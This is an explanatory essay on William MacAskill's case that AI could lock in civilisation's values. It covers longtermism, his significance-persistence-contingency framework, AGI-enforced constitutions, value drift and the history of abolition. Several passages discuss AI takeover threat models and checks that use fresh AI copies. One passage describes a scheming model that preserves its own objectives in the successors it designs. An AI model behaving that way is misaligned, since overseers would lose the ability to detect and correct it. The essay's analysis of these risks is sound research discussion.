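# William MacAskill's case for careers spent preventing AI from locking in values

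## What MacAskill means by value lock-in

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He now works at Forethought, a research group focused on the arrival of advanced AI. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and in later essays, he has argued that AI could let whoever holds power lock in civilisation's values for as long as civilisation lasts, and that some people should spend their careers preventing this.

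### Longtermism

MacAskill's argument rests on longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now have. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave three premises for it: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive today can affect the world those future people will inhabit. He illustrates the first premise with a hiker who drops some glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years, the delay is no reason to leave it there. To support the second, he estimates that if humanity survives only as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive now, and that the ratio rises to millions or more if civilisation outlasts the Earth.

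Longtermism in this sense is weaker than what MacAskill calls strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is the most important priority. He is confident of the weaker view and less happy to defend the strong one in public. He thinks the difference hardly matters in practice yet, because he guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1 percent of its resources on protecting future generations and said he would be very happy with 1 percent.

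In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) points out that people on the other side of the world exist whatever anyone does, while nearly all the people of the far future are hypothetical. This is a difficulty for the glass example, because many philosophers think that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody.

Plant's objection matters more for some longtermist projects than others. MacAskill distinguishes between increasing civilisation's duration, by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, and improving its quality, so that the people who do live have better lives. He concedes that preventing extinction doesn't benefit future people so much as allow them to exist, so the case for it depends heavily on the claim that their absence would be a loss. The case for improving quality depends less on that claim, since somebody will be living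 in that future anyway. Plant's objection still applies in part, because any policy big enough to alter the far future also alters who gets born, and so makes no particular person better off. MacAskill answers that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone in it.

Value lock-in is a form of what MacAskill calls "trajectory change", a lasting change in how good civilisation is on average, as distinct from whether it exists. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, he guesses that the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 percent of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. If so, trajectory changes have over a hundred times the potential upside of keeping civilisation going, though he adds that it is often less clear how to make progress on them. He puts the chance of value lock-in this century above 10 percent, and the chance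 that it ever happens, if civilisation doesn't end first, above 80 percent. He expected to disagree with several of his estimates by the time the book came out.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

In the book, MacAskill compares lasting changes by multiplying three quantities. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the technical version.

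- Significance (S) is the average value the change adds per unit of time: how much better the world is while the change lasts.
- Persistence (P) is how long it lasts.
- Contingency (C) is the share of that time for which the world would have lacked the change if nobody had taken the action in question.

The long-term value of the action is then S × P × C.

In an example with invented numbers, campaigners win a law that makes the world better by 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years. Without them, other campaigners would have won the same law 200 years later. The first campaign therefore made a difference for 200 of the 1,000 years, which is a contingency of 0.2, and its value is 10 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 units.

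If significance, persistence or contingency is zero, so is their product. A law that nobody obeys has no significance, and a law that parliament repeals on the day it passes has no persistence. If a rival campaign would have won the same vote at the same time, the contingency is zero and the campaigners made no difference, however good the law is and however long it lasts.

Suppose instead that values are about to be locked in for a million years, so that a country without the law when lock-in begins will never get it. The campaign is then worth 10 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 10 million units, which is 5,000 times as much as before. Lock-in raises persistence, and it also raises contingency because no later campaign can make up for this one's failure.

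A caveat in the end notes deserves more weight than MacAskill gives it. Under uncertainty, the expected value of the product is not the product of the expected values. Suppose (invented numbers again) that a value worth 10 units a year is equally likely to last a million years but triumph without any campaigning, or to last a century but depend wholly on today's campaigners. The true expected value of campaigning is 500 units, but averaging each factor separately and then multiplying gives about 2.5 million. MacAskill says the point "will not be hugely important" for his purposes. It would be important if the values most likely to last were also the most likely to win regardless, which could happen whenever values spread by out-competing others.

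Plant's main complaint about the framework is that the book has no historical case that convincingly scores on all three factors. MacAskill gives most space to the abolition of slavery. Plant supposes, generously by his own account, that the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years. That would be a magnificent achievement, but over the million years of the book's subtitle its contingency is 0.0003. MacAskill rates the contingency much higher. He thinks it more likely than not that if history were rerun a hundred times, between ten and ninety of the runs would reach today's technology with at least 1 percent of the world's population enslaved. But this estimate is about the present day, and those worlds might still have abolished slavery later. The case for lasting influence has to rest on something new, which for MacAskill is AI.

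### From molten glass to path-dependence

In his 2022 book, MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. He compares present-day society to soft glass that "can be blown into many shapes" but may sooner or later cool and set (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). The result could be beautiful or deformed, or the glass could shatter while it is still hot. Shattering stands for the loss of the future altogether, and a deformed vessel for a long future under bad values.

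Schliesser identifies the contentious claims behind MacAskill's glass metaphor: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to run from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". MacAskill illustrates this tendency with the US Constitution, among other examples. Its most recent amendment was ratified in 1992, and only because a Texas undergraduate had revived a proposal James Madison made in 1789. The case suggests that even very rigid institutions can still change a little, which makes it hard to say when lock-in has happened.

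*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) studies what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper defines lock-in more exactly, in terms of a fall in uncertainty. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before that time, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

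Finnveden and colleagues have in mind the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. They count as lock-in anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is, even if an alien civilisation eventually ends it.

Finnveden and colleagues deliberately defined lock-in by what is probable rather than what is possible. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had described it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Applying Ord's definition means deciding who could change them, which is hard when the beings in question were designed not to want the change. The probabilistic definition also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. It groups a leader who rashly fixes a personal best guess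 with a thoughtful society that has reflected for ages and remains open to argument, but will probably not change its mind, simply because it has already heard the arguments. Lock-in in this sense is therefore not necessarily bad.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, and in 2025 he stopped building on the word anyway. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which he wrote, is a reply to the objection that the effects of present actions wash out over very long periods, with extinction as the one exception. To answer it he needs effects that meet three conditions:

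1. They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
2. In expectation, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life.
3. They predictably change the expected value of the future.

He calls such effects persistent path-dependence. Lock-in, he says, is a large amount of it, with no sharp boundary between the two, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty must disappear before something counts as locked in. The first two conditions are contingency and persistence again. The third is stricter than significance, because a change might make an enormous difference to the far future and still fail the condition if nobody today can tell whether the difference is for better or worse.

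The change of terms also helps with an objection by the economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that the book treats two processes as one. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids deviation, while in the second, decentralised competition gradually selects the fittest values. Either could end with values that no longer change. But if competition would have selected the same values whatever campaigners or anyone else did, the outcome fails the first condition.

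### Hard cases

The QWERTY keyboard is economists' stock example of lock-in. Typists learned the layout their machines had, so manufacturers kept making it, and the supposedly better Dvorak layout never caught on. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found "approximately zero". He thinks the Dvorak layout owes a good deal of its reputation to its inventor's skill at self-publicity. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis also found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior, according to a reader's comment quoting them under the 2017 blog post *Vox gets QWERTY wrong*.

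MacAskill's other reason, which would hold even if Dvorak were better, is that someone who expected to type for a million years would take the trouble to switch. The effort of switching can keep a standard in place for decades, but it is trivial compared with a million years of use. Values are different because people who hold them have a reason to resist changing them. A typist with a bad keyboard would like a better one, but a committed fascist does not want to become a liberal or let liberals run the country, and a committed liberal feels the same way about fascism.

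MacAskill turned against the ordinary sense of "lock-in" because of rulers who could change their minds but never will. The word implies that there is no way out, but a regime that shapes society to its liking indefinitely could stop at any time. The Forethought essay treats such regimes as among the central cases the concept should cover. Ord's wording handles them badly, while a definition in terms of probability covers them because it depends only on how unlikely the rulers are to relent.

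One could instead call a society locked in when its state persists with high probability. But this definition excludes a society that swings between boom and bust forever, because no single state persists, even though the society is confined to a narrow range of paths. MacAskill warns that broadening "persist" enough to include the cycle may also include cases that nobody would call lock-in.

In MacAskill's last and hardest case, either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. Even if the winner's system of government changed beyond recognition over the following centuries, MacAskill thinks that which country won could affect the expected value of the long-run future. The first condition looks easy to meet here, and the second is at least arguable. The third requires judging now which country's victory would be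 better in the very long run.

MacAskill replies that longtermists already make judgements of this sort. If AI systems seized control from people, some civilisation would probably carry on, so anyone who gives priority to preventing an AI takeover must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that comparison but rule out one between American and Chinese futures. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make the American and Chinese futures any easier to compare, and a sceptic can consistently doubt both judgements.

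### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for careers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI can make the values of those in power last for as long as civilisation does, or for a large part of that time.
2. Which values would last is still open, and the result could be badly wrong.
3. People alive now can affect the result, in a direction they can foresee.
4. So some people should make this their work.

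The first premise is about what AI makes feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say they mostly argue for feasibility, not likelihood. MacAskill therefore also needs the claim that somebody would use the means once they existed. He thinks this is fairly likely, because attempts to entrench power or ideology are common in history.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, that a person choosing this career would do more good than by spending the same years on, say, preventing pandemics or relieving poverty. Plant shows a similar gap in the argument for longtermism by applying its three premises to philosophers. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that helping them is a key moral priority. The word "some" makes the assumption about careers easier to believe, since preventing lock-in has to be the better choice only for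 the next few people to take it up, not for everyone who wants to do good.

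## Whether AI could make values permanent

MacAskill's first premise is that AI could make values last as long as civilisation does. This goes against the historical record. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed, but he claims that the changes had particular causes and that AI could remove most of them.

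### Why values have changed so far

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues discuss what can destabilize a regime. Conquest is the most obvious cause, but foreigners can also do so without invading. Japan's government had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

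Rulers also die, and their successors have ideas of their own. In democracies the whole electorate is gradually replaced too, and parents have never been able to pass on their values unchanged. It is unclear how much death matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, evidently because most lose it in other ways.

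Values often change through rebellion, which usually needs soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. New technology changes values more slowly. Farming brought people together in large settlements and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

An AGI need not age, and an army of loyal machines would not join a coup. A world government would have no foreign enemies. New inventions would stop disrupting society once all major technologies exist, a point Finnveden and colleagues call technological maturity.

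### An AGI-enforced constitution

MacAskill's main example, in his 2025 essay for Forethought, is a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means. It could run the country itself, or the government could build every police and military robot to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
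3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, reload the original from time to time and have it check that they still hold to the constitution.

No earlier regime could have taken the fourth step. American judges have to work out what James Madison would have thought of a modern case, but MacAskill compares this regime to one that could conjure up Madison's ghost and ask him.

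The third step relies on error correction, which computer engineers understand well. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given place before the next check. If the regime keeps three copies and uses the majority reading, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about 0.03 percent, and with five copies to about 0.001 percent. This protects against accidents that affect the copies separately, but not against a misunderstanding of the constitution in the original, which every copy would share.

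The constitution need not come from a tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues mention that it could require future decisions to be democratic, ban certain weapons, require reverence for some religion, or require always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. MacAskill adds that two rival countries could bind themselves by treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's robots would obey the treaty.

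The weakest step is the first, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, its values would only have to be close to the intended ones, and a dominant power could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any competing AI. They add that a failure of alignment would probably leave misaligned AI systems in charge, rather than return us to business as usual.

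In that case, values that nobody chose might still get locked in. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how a scheming model that designs its successor could preserve its own objectives in it, and so compromise every later model in the line. Checking later models against the original would not help, because the original would itself be scheming.

### Rulers, successors and selves

MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill says such a regime could last forever if there were no outside interference.

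This example depends mostly on the copies. If Sandberg is right, a Stalin who merely stopped ageing would still have been in danger from colleagues and generals. But copies might not be loyal either. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. In a Politburo of Stalins, each copy might expect to be in charge. An AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution avoids this problem, which makes it a better example for MacAskill than the more vivid one of Stalin.

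A regime could also keep its values without keeping its rulers. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime whose population had been made to support it sincerely would hardly need surveillance. MacAskill thinks this is much more likely than the permanent dictatorship people tend to picture, which resembles *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime.

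Values could also become permanent without a dictator, if people design their successors to share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents and companies could end it by making sure the next generation agrees with them.

The last way of controlling future values is to alter one's own. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist might make their loyalty permanent to prove their commitment. Some of these changes would be self-sustaining, since someone who chooses both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey that teacher has no motive to undo the choice. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people who alter their values will also hold power for a very long time.

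### Power without rivals

These methods all work better for someone nobody can challenge. A world dictator would face no foreign competition and would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill thinks people who seize such power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the results would probably be worse than under a dictator chosen at random. He thinks a dictatorship would make other futures much less likely without ruling them out, since the dictator might reflect or give up power.

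Values could also become permanent while many powers survive, if defence became far easier than attack. In MacAskill's example of space, if nobody can conquer a well-defended star system, whoever gets there first can keep it, and the first division of the stars shapes every later one. The strongest groups at the time of settlement would gain most if star systems went to whoever claimed them first, and the richest would gain most if they were auctioned. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

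A lasting advantage for defenders in space is the most speculative of his mechanisms. He concedes that defenders have had the advantage before, in the age of castles and in trench warfare, and that attackers always found a way to overcome it. Space may be different because of the distances, but no one has fought a war there.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A new regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. If they can keep doing this, their hold on power becomes permanent. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

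The doubling greatly changes a regime's chance of lasting, as an example, again with invented numbers, shows. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in every decade has about half a percent chance of lasting 500 years. Now suppose the 10 percent chance applies to each stage, where the first stage lasts a decade and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. The regime then has a 17 percent chance of surviving 17 stages, which cover 1.3 million years.

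For that to happen, the yearly risk has to halve at every stage. Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons why it might keep falling. Knowledge of how to build stable AGI would accumulate, and a regime could spread the work over centuries. It could also first make society stable in general and decide later which values to fix. They add that AI could bring so many upheavals in a single year that leaders would want far more stability than today's just to survive their own lifetimes. Once they had achieved that, adding more stability might take little extra effort. But all of this assumes that nobody can overthrow the regime in the meantime.

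MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. He thinks America's founders may already have passed it. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into AGI-enforced institutions.

### How long it could last

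*AGI and Lock-in* makes the strongest claim about how long values could last. It argues that with AGI, institutions could probably pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storing information and resisting outside disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems can be given the right goals and made to keep them. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by forbidding all change. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth and survive any changes in the universe over that time. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could last that long.

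They don't claim that the future depends on who is first able to lock in values. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later change, or most people would come to agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. Either would weaken MacAskill's second premise. They also don't claim that lock-in would take a determined effort, since values might settle by default once people stop dying, technology stops changing and anyone can easily align an AI with any goal. That would make his case easier to argue, because he wouldn't have to show that anyone would try to lock in their values.

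### Would the values drift?

Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their founders indefinitely, yet their values change. People's values also change within one lifetime. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep altering it, and it "consistently rots".

None of these examples includes anything like MacAskill's fourth step. A firm can't ask its dead founder whether it has strayed from its original aims, and a 60-year-old can't ask their 20-year-old self. Software is the closest comparison, but its problems come from people editing it and from changes in the systems around it, while the old version on a disk stays unchanged. So the reply to Hanson's analogies succeeds, though the changing surroundings remain a problem.

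An AGI that governs a changing world has to learn about it, and learning might alter its values. Engineers could easily prevent this if the values sat in a separate part of the system, which they could keep fixed while the rest went on learning. *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by a writer known as beren that AI systems produced by machine learning are often not built this way. In one common method, developers reward a system for good behaviour until it behaves well, without ever giving it a distinct list of goals that engineers could keep fixed. Designers favour such systems because they are cheaper to run.

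Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI's values are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. They propose that an institution could control its own drift even if individual AIs are unreliable. It could reset most of the AIs it uses often, and put important decisions to several fresh copies of the original AI, giving each the same information in a different order. If the verdict depended on the order, something would be wrong. Less-informed copies could also question better-informed ones and report any conclusion that the original would never have accepted.

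It is still unclear what counts as drift. If the fresh copies hear all the new evidence and agree with the AGI they are checking, they may have learned something, or the evidence may have corrupted them too. Finnveden and colleagues say an institution worried about this could ban the troublesome ideas, all philosophy, or, as a last resort, technological progress. They also acknowledge that open-minded institutions might all converge on similar behaviour, for example if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to inquire could lock in different values.

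So the reply to the objection about separable values works well for a regime that is willing to give up further inquiry, but is much weaker for one that isn't. This is not reassuring, because it means the easiest values to preserve are those of people who don't want to examine them. But a regime that bans research to protect its values could be threatened by rivals who continue it.

### Would anyone get the chance?

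Hanson's second objection is that MacAskill assumes one power will take over the world. Hanson finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks the only scenario in the book that seems able to end the competition is "foom", a jump from below-human to vastly superhuman AI so sudden that whoever has it can overpower everyone else. He has long doubted that this will happen.

MacAskill has two replies. First, lock-in doesn't need a world ruler, because single countries could fix their own constitutions and rivals could sign AGI-enforced treaties. This works only if the countries can't conquer or outgrow one another, or if the treaty covers everyone who could. Second, his essay for Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could turn a small lead into a decisive one even without a jump. That is a real alternative to foom,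 but Hanson's objection still partly applies because the explosion also depends on very fast progress and on rivals failing to catch up or intervene.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important ever, raises the same difficulty in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), where he names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. He thinks technology could plausibly remove such causes of change as ageing, generational change, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its subjects are doing. He is least sure that it would remove military competition, because advanced societies could still attack each other.

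Karnofsky replies to his own doubt by distinguishing three futures. Governments might lock in whatever they choose, competition might fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, or the world might remain open and unpredictable. He argues that if what happens this century determines which of the three we get, the century matters enormously even if nobody locks anything in. This is a good defence of the century's importance, but it gives less support to MacAskill, who needs a way for particular people's values to last, because only the first future clearly provides one.

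Karnofsky also argues that an open society is likely to lock itself in eventually, because it has to keep avoiding lock-in and may never get to choose again once it stops. If an open society had a 1-in-1,000 chance of locking itself in each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of still being open after 1,000 years and almost no chance after 10,000. The argument is sound if the yearly risk doesn't fall, but it could fall if people who fear lock-in get better at preventing it.

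Finally, Hanson argues that even a power which ruled Earth would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so lock-in could not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues already allow for this in their definition, and it does little to weaken their argument. A billion years is a thousand times the million-year view in the subtitle of MacAskill's book, and few people would be reassured to learn that a bad regime would end after that long.

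### Whether effects wash out

MacAskill wrote his 2025 essay to answer the wash-out objection, which draws on the observation that nearly everything people did thousands of years ago seems to have had no lasting effect on how good the world is, or none they could have foreseen.

MacAskill answers with the analogy of a roulette wheel. The ball's path is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. Likewise, past change is weak evidence about the future if its causes are about to stop. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

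This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can last, but a weaker answer to the claim that nobody can foresee which lasting effects will be good. It holds for a sadistic dictator, who would be bad over any timescale. In most choices between rival governments or constitutions, though, knowing that the outcome will last doesn't tell us which outcome to hope for.

### A slower and more crowded transition

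MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he had once written a sceptical article, which he dated to 2017, about the idea that we live at a uniquely important time. Technological progress had been steady for a century, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that to change. By 2025 he took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon after. He thought that reasoning from how a particular thing works had predicted Covid, solar power and AI better than assuming that broad trends would continue. He also thought the next five to ten years were unusually likely to produce AGI, because companies were increasing their spending on AI at a rate they could not sustain for long. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, tended not to share his views.

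Expected timelines to AGI shortened again in 2026. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the year's evidence had moved his forecast about a year earlier. He now thought AI could plausibly do all of AI research by 2028, though he still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. He quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

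MacAskill has moved towards Hanson on how suddenly AGI will pull ahead, which is a separate question from when it will arrive. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on how we survive the 'intelligence explosion'* (2026), recorded in February and released in April, he called the old picture of AI shooting past human level "quite incorrect", because AI had by then been at human level in many respects for some time. He said that his colleague Tom Davidson and others still gave a massive leap a 10 to 20 percent chance, but that their best guess was closer to five years of progress in one. Wiblin thinks that replacing a company's whole staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, if a shortage of computing power holds research back, or might raise it ten- or twentyfold.

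Slower progress gives other people time to react. MacAskill points out that Nvidia already limits how many chips it sells to any one company so that its customers keep competing with each other. He adds that governments could likewise act to stop a rival state from pulling far ahead. He now thinks an extreme concentration of power is less inevitable, which he welcomes.

Five years of progress in one year is still fast. If two companies both move at that speed, the one three months behind lacks what would ordinarily be 15 months of progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* warns that such a jump could skip the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation. A takeover remains possible but is no longer the default expectation, so the Stalin and world-government examples are somewhat less persuasive.

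The other mechanisms don't require a takeover, because people could still design their successors, alter themselves, sign AGI-enforced treaties and divide up the stars without one. But competition has to stop at some point, either through agreement or because attacking no longer benefits the attacker. If it never stops, the values that survive may be the most competitive ones, even if people campaigned for others.

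## Whether today's values should be kept open

If AI can make values permanent, the values people hold when the technology arrives matter a great deal. MacAskill's second premise is that those values are still undecided and could turn out to be very bad. He argues for this mostly from history. He thinks people hold many of their moral views partly by luck, and he examines the abolition of slavery most closely.

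### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill doubts the common view that slavery was bound to end because the arguments against it were so strong or because industrial economies stopped needing it. In his August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that few historians still believe economics determined abolition, and that most see it as a cultural change. He compares Britain with the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy, where petitions against slavery got almost no signatures. He thinks the Industrial Revolution could easily have started there, and that the moral outlook that spread with it might then have been very different.

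MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian who studies the origins of British abolitionism. Brown told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove whether abolition was likely, because nobody knows what would have happened if Britain had not abolished its slave trade in 1807. But he thinks abolition was "very unlikely". Slavery was still hugely valuable in the 19th century, and he knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop.

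Enslaved people had always resisted, so Brown looks for the origins of opposition among people who were not enslaved. Earlier critics had mostly attacked particular practices, and no organised movement had set out to end slavery everywhere. In the 16th century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans, and Islamic revivals in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians.

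The Quakers were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. They had no priesthood that could silence a dissenter, and they were pacifists. Many lived in northern colonies such as Pennsylvania, where slaves never made up more than a fifth of the population, so they knew slavery well but could oppose it without overturning their own society. In the 1760s and 1770s, worried that they had become less devout than their grandparents, the Quakers began to expel members who kept slaves. The Quakers of Barbados, where the economy depended on slave-grown sugar, never became significant abolitionists.

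Abolition looks contingent because so many conditions had to coincide. But Brown thinks it might have happened even if the Quakers had never existed, since evangelical preachers also turned against slavery, partly because planters would not let them preach to slaves. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser adds that MacAskill passes over other critics of slavery, including Adam Smith and arguably the early Stoics, and the many cultures that had no slavery. If opposition had more independent sources, abolition depended less on any one of them.

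MacAskill considers whether abolition was part of a general rise of liberalism, which would make it less of an accident. He replies that liberalism probably wasn't necessary for modern technology. He guesses that China or another country would have developed it without liberalism, though perhaps a little later. This guess is hard to test because every country that industrialised after Britain did so in a world that Britain had already changed.

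Schliesser mainly objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with the abolition of slavery, which also took revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. Schliesser points out that the book never mentions Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. MacAskill does say that a full history would cover resistance by enslaved people, but he concentrates on the campaigners because he is looking for the parts of the story that are hardest to explain. That focus is sensible when looking for contingency, but it is a poor way to judge how much the campaigners achieved. Brown himself says that ideals were not enough and that abolition also had to seem useful to powerful people.

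A reviewer of *What We Owe The Future* in Asterisk asks what share of the people who tried to affect the long-term future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that later developed quite different values. The example of the abolitionists can't show how often such efforts succeed, since MacAskill chose them because they succeeded.

A delay of 300 years, the figure Plant allowed, would be enough for MacAskill's argument, even if slavery would eventually have ended without the abolitionists. If Britain had kept its slave trade until 2107 instead of abolishing it in 1807, the first society to build AGI might well have held slaves.

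### AGI in ancient Rome

MacAskill also uses attitudes to animals as an example. Most of the world's vegetarians live in India, where the practice goes back to religious teachings thousands of years old. He suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had happened there, people might now find it hard to believe that any society would raise billions of animals in confinement for food.

He also argues that much apparent moral agreement comes from one culture becoming powerful. For instance, most societies in history allowed polygamy, and monogamy spread largely because Europeans colonised other peoples or other countries imitated Europeans. The popularity of a value is therefore weak evidence that people reasoned their way to it.

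Today's values could still be right by luck. To illustrate the danger of locking them in, MacAskill imagines second-century Romans developing AGI. They keep slaves, watch people fight to the death for fun, and find the idea of women's rights ludicrous. He says he would worry about Nero or Caligula building AGI even if it stayed under human control. AI systems are currently property, and a society that accepted slavery might fill the future with sentient digital slaves.

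Marcus Aurelius would be a better example than Nero or Caligula, because hardly anyone needs persuading that tyrants should not have AGI. He also ruled in the second century, while they ruled in the first. He was a Stoic philosopher whose writings people still read for moral guidance. If he had made his values permanent, he would probably have meant well, but his empire had slaves and gladiators.

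MacAskill thinks we are morally better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views. He therefore fears that even good people today could do great harm by locking in values they have not examined. He expects the resulting future would still be good, but only a tiny fraction as good as it could have been.

We judge the Romans by our own standards, and if those standards are accidental, so is our verdict. MacAskill explains in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, that he doesn't need objective moral facts to answer this difficulty. Someone who rejects such facts can ask instead what they would want after an ideal process of reflection.

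In the same series, he and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that people of almost any moral outlook should think the present world has gone badly wrong. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans, who give equal weight to people everywhere, see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and anyone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them suffering on farms. These outlooks conflict, but if any of them is right, most people are making a serious moral mistake.

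Schliesser questions whether values are especially open to change today. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of intense philosophical competition that ended in a more rigid culture. Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and that he complains elsewhere in the book about growing cultural uniformity. These objections weaken MacAskill's metaphor of molten glass more than his argument about AI, which requires only that values can change more easily now than they could after someone had used AI to fix them.

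### Would people come to agree anyway?

MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours several arguments against his own pessimism. One is that anyone who thinks carefully for long enough may arrive at the moral truth. People in 10,000 years will presumably have excellent physics and chemistry, so perhaps they will have excellent ethics too. He is open to this but gives it less weight than some other longtermists do, because moral progress would need a long peaceful period and leaders who wanted to find out where they were wrong. He guesses that no one has ever gained power and immediately hired advisers to change their own ideology.

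People might also drop bad values once they knew all the facts. If a society oppresses a group because it believes the group is less intelligent, better evidence should remove the excuse. MacAskill replies that people usually choose their facts to suit their morals. Brown's history of slavery supports him, because the justifications changed a great deal while slavery continued. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature, whereas medieval Christians and Muslims thought it acceptable to enslave people of other faiths.

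Brown also tells of West African princes who traded in slaves until they were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. After they were freed and taken home, they went back to slave trading, though they knew from experience what slavery was like.

MacAskill finds trade more promising. Suppose one group wants enormous monuments in its honour and plans to create workers to build them, while another group wants those workers to be happy. If making them happy adds 1 percent to the cost, the second group can pay the extra and both get nearly everything they want. He thinks such bargains would often be cheap in a rich future because many people are indifferent to others' welfare, but very few want suffering for its own sake.

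Trade works less well when both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If one group would fill a galaxy with beings in constant bliss and another would fill it with people who have friendships and achievements, they may have to divide it, and each will regard the other's half as wasted. People could also make threats to win concessions, a problem the *Better Futures* essays discuss.

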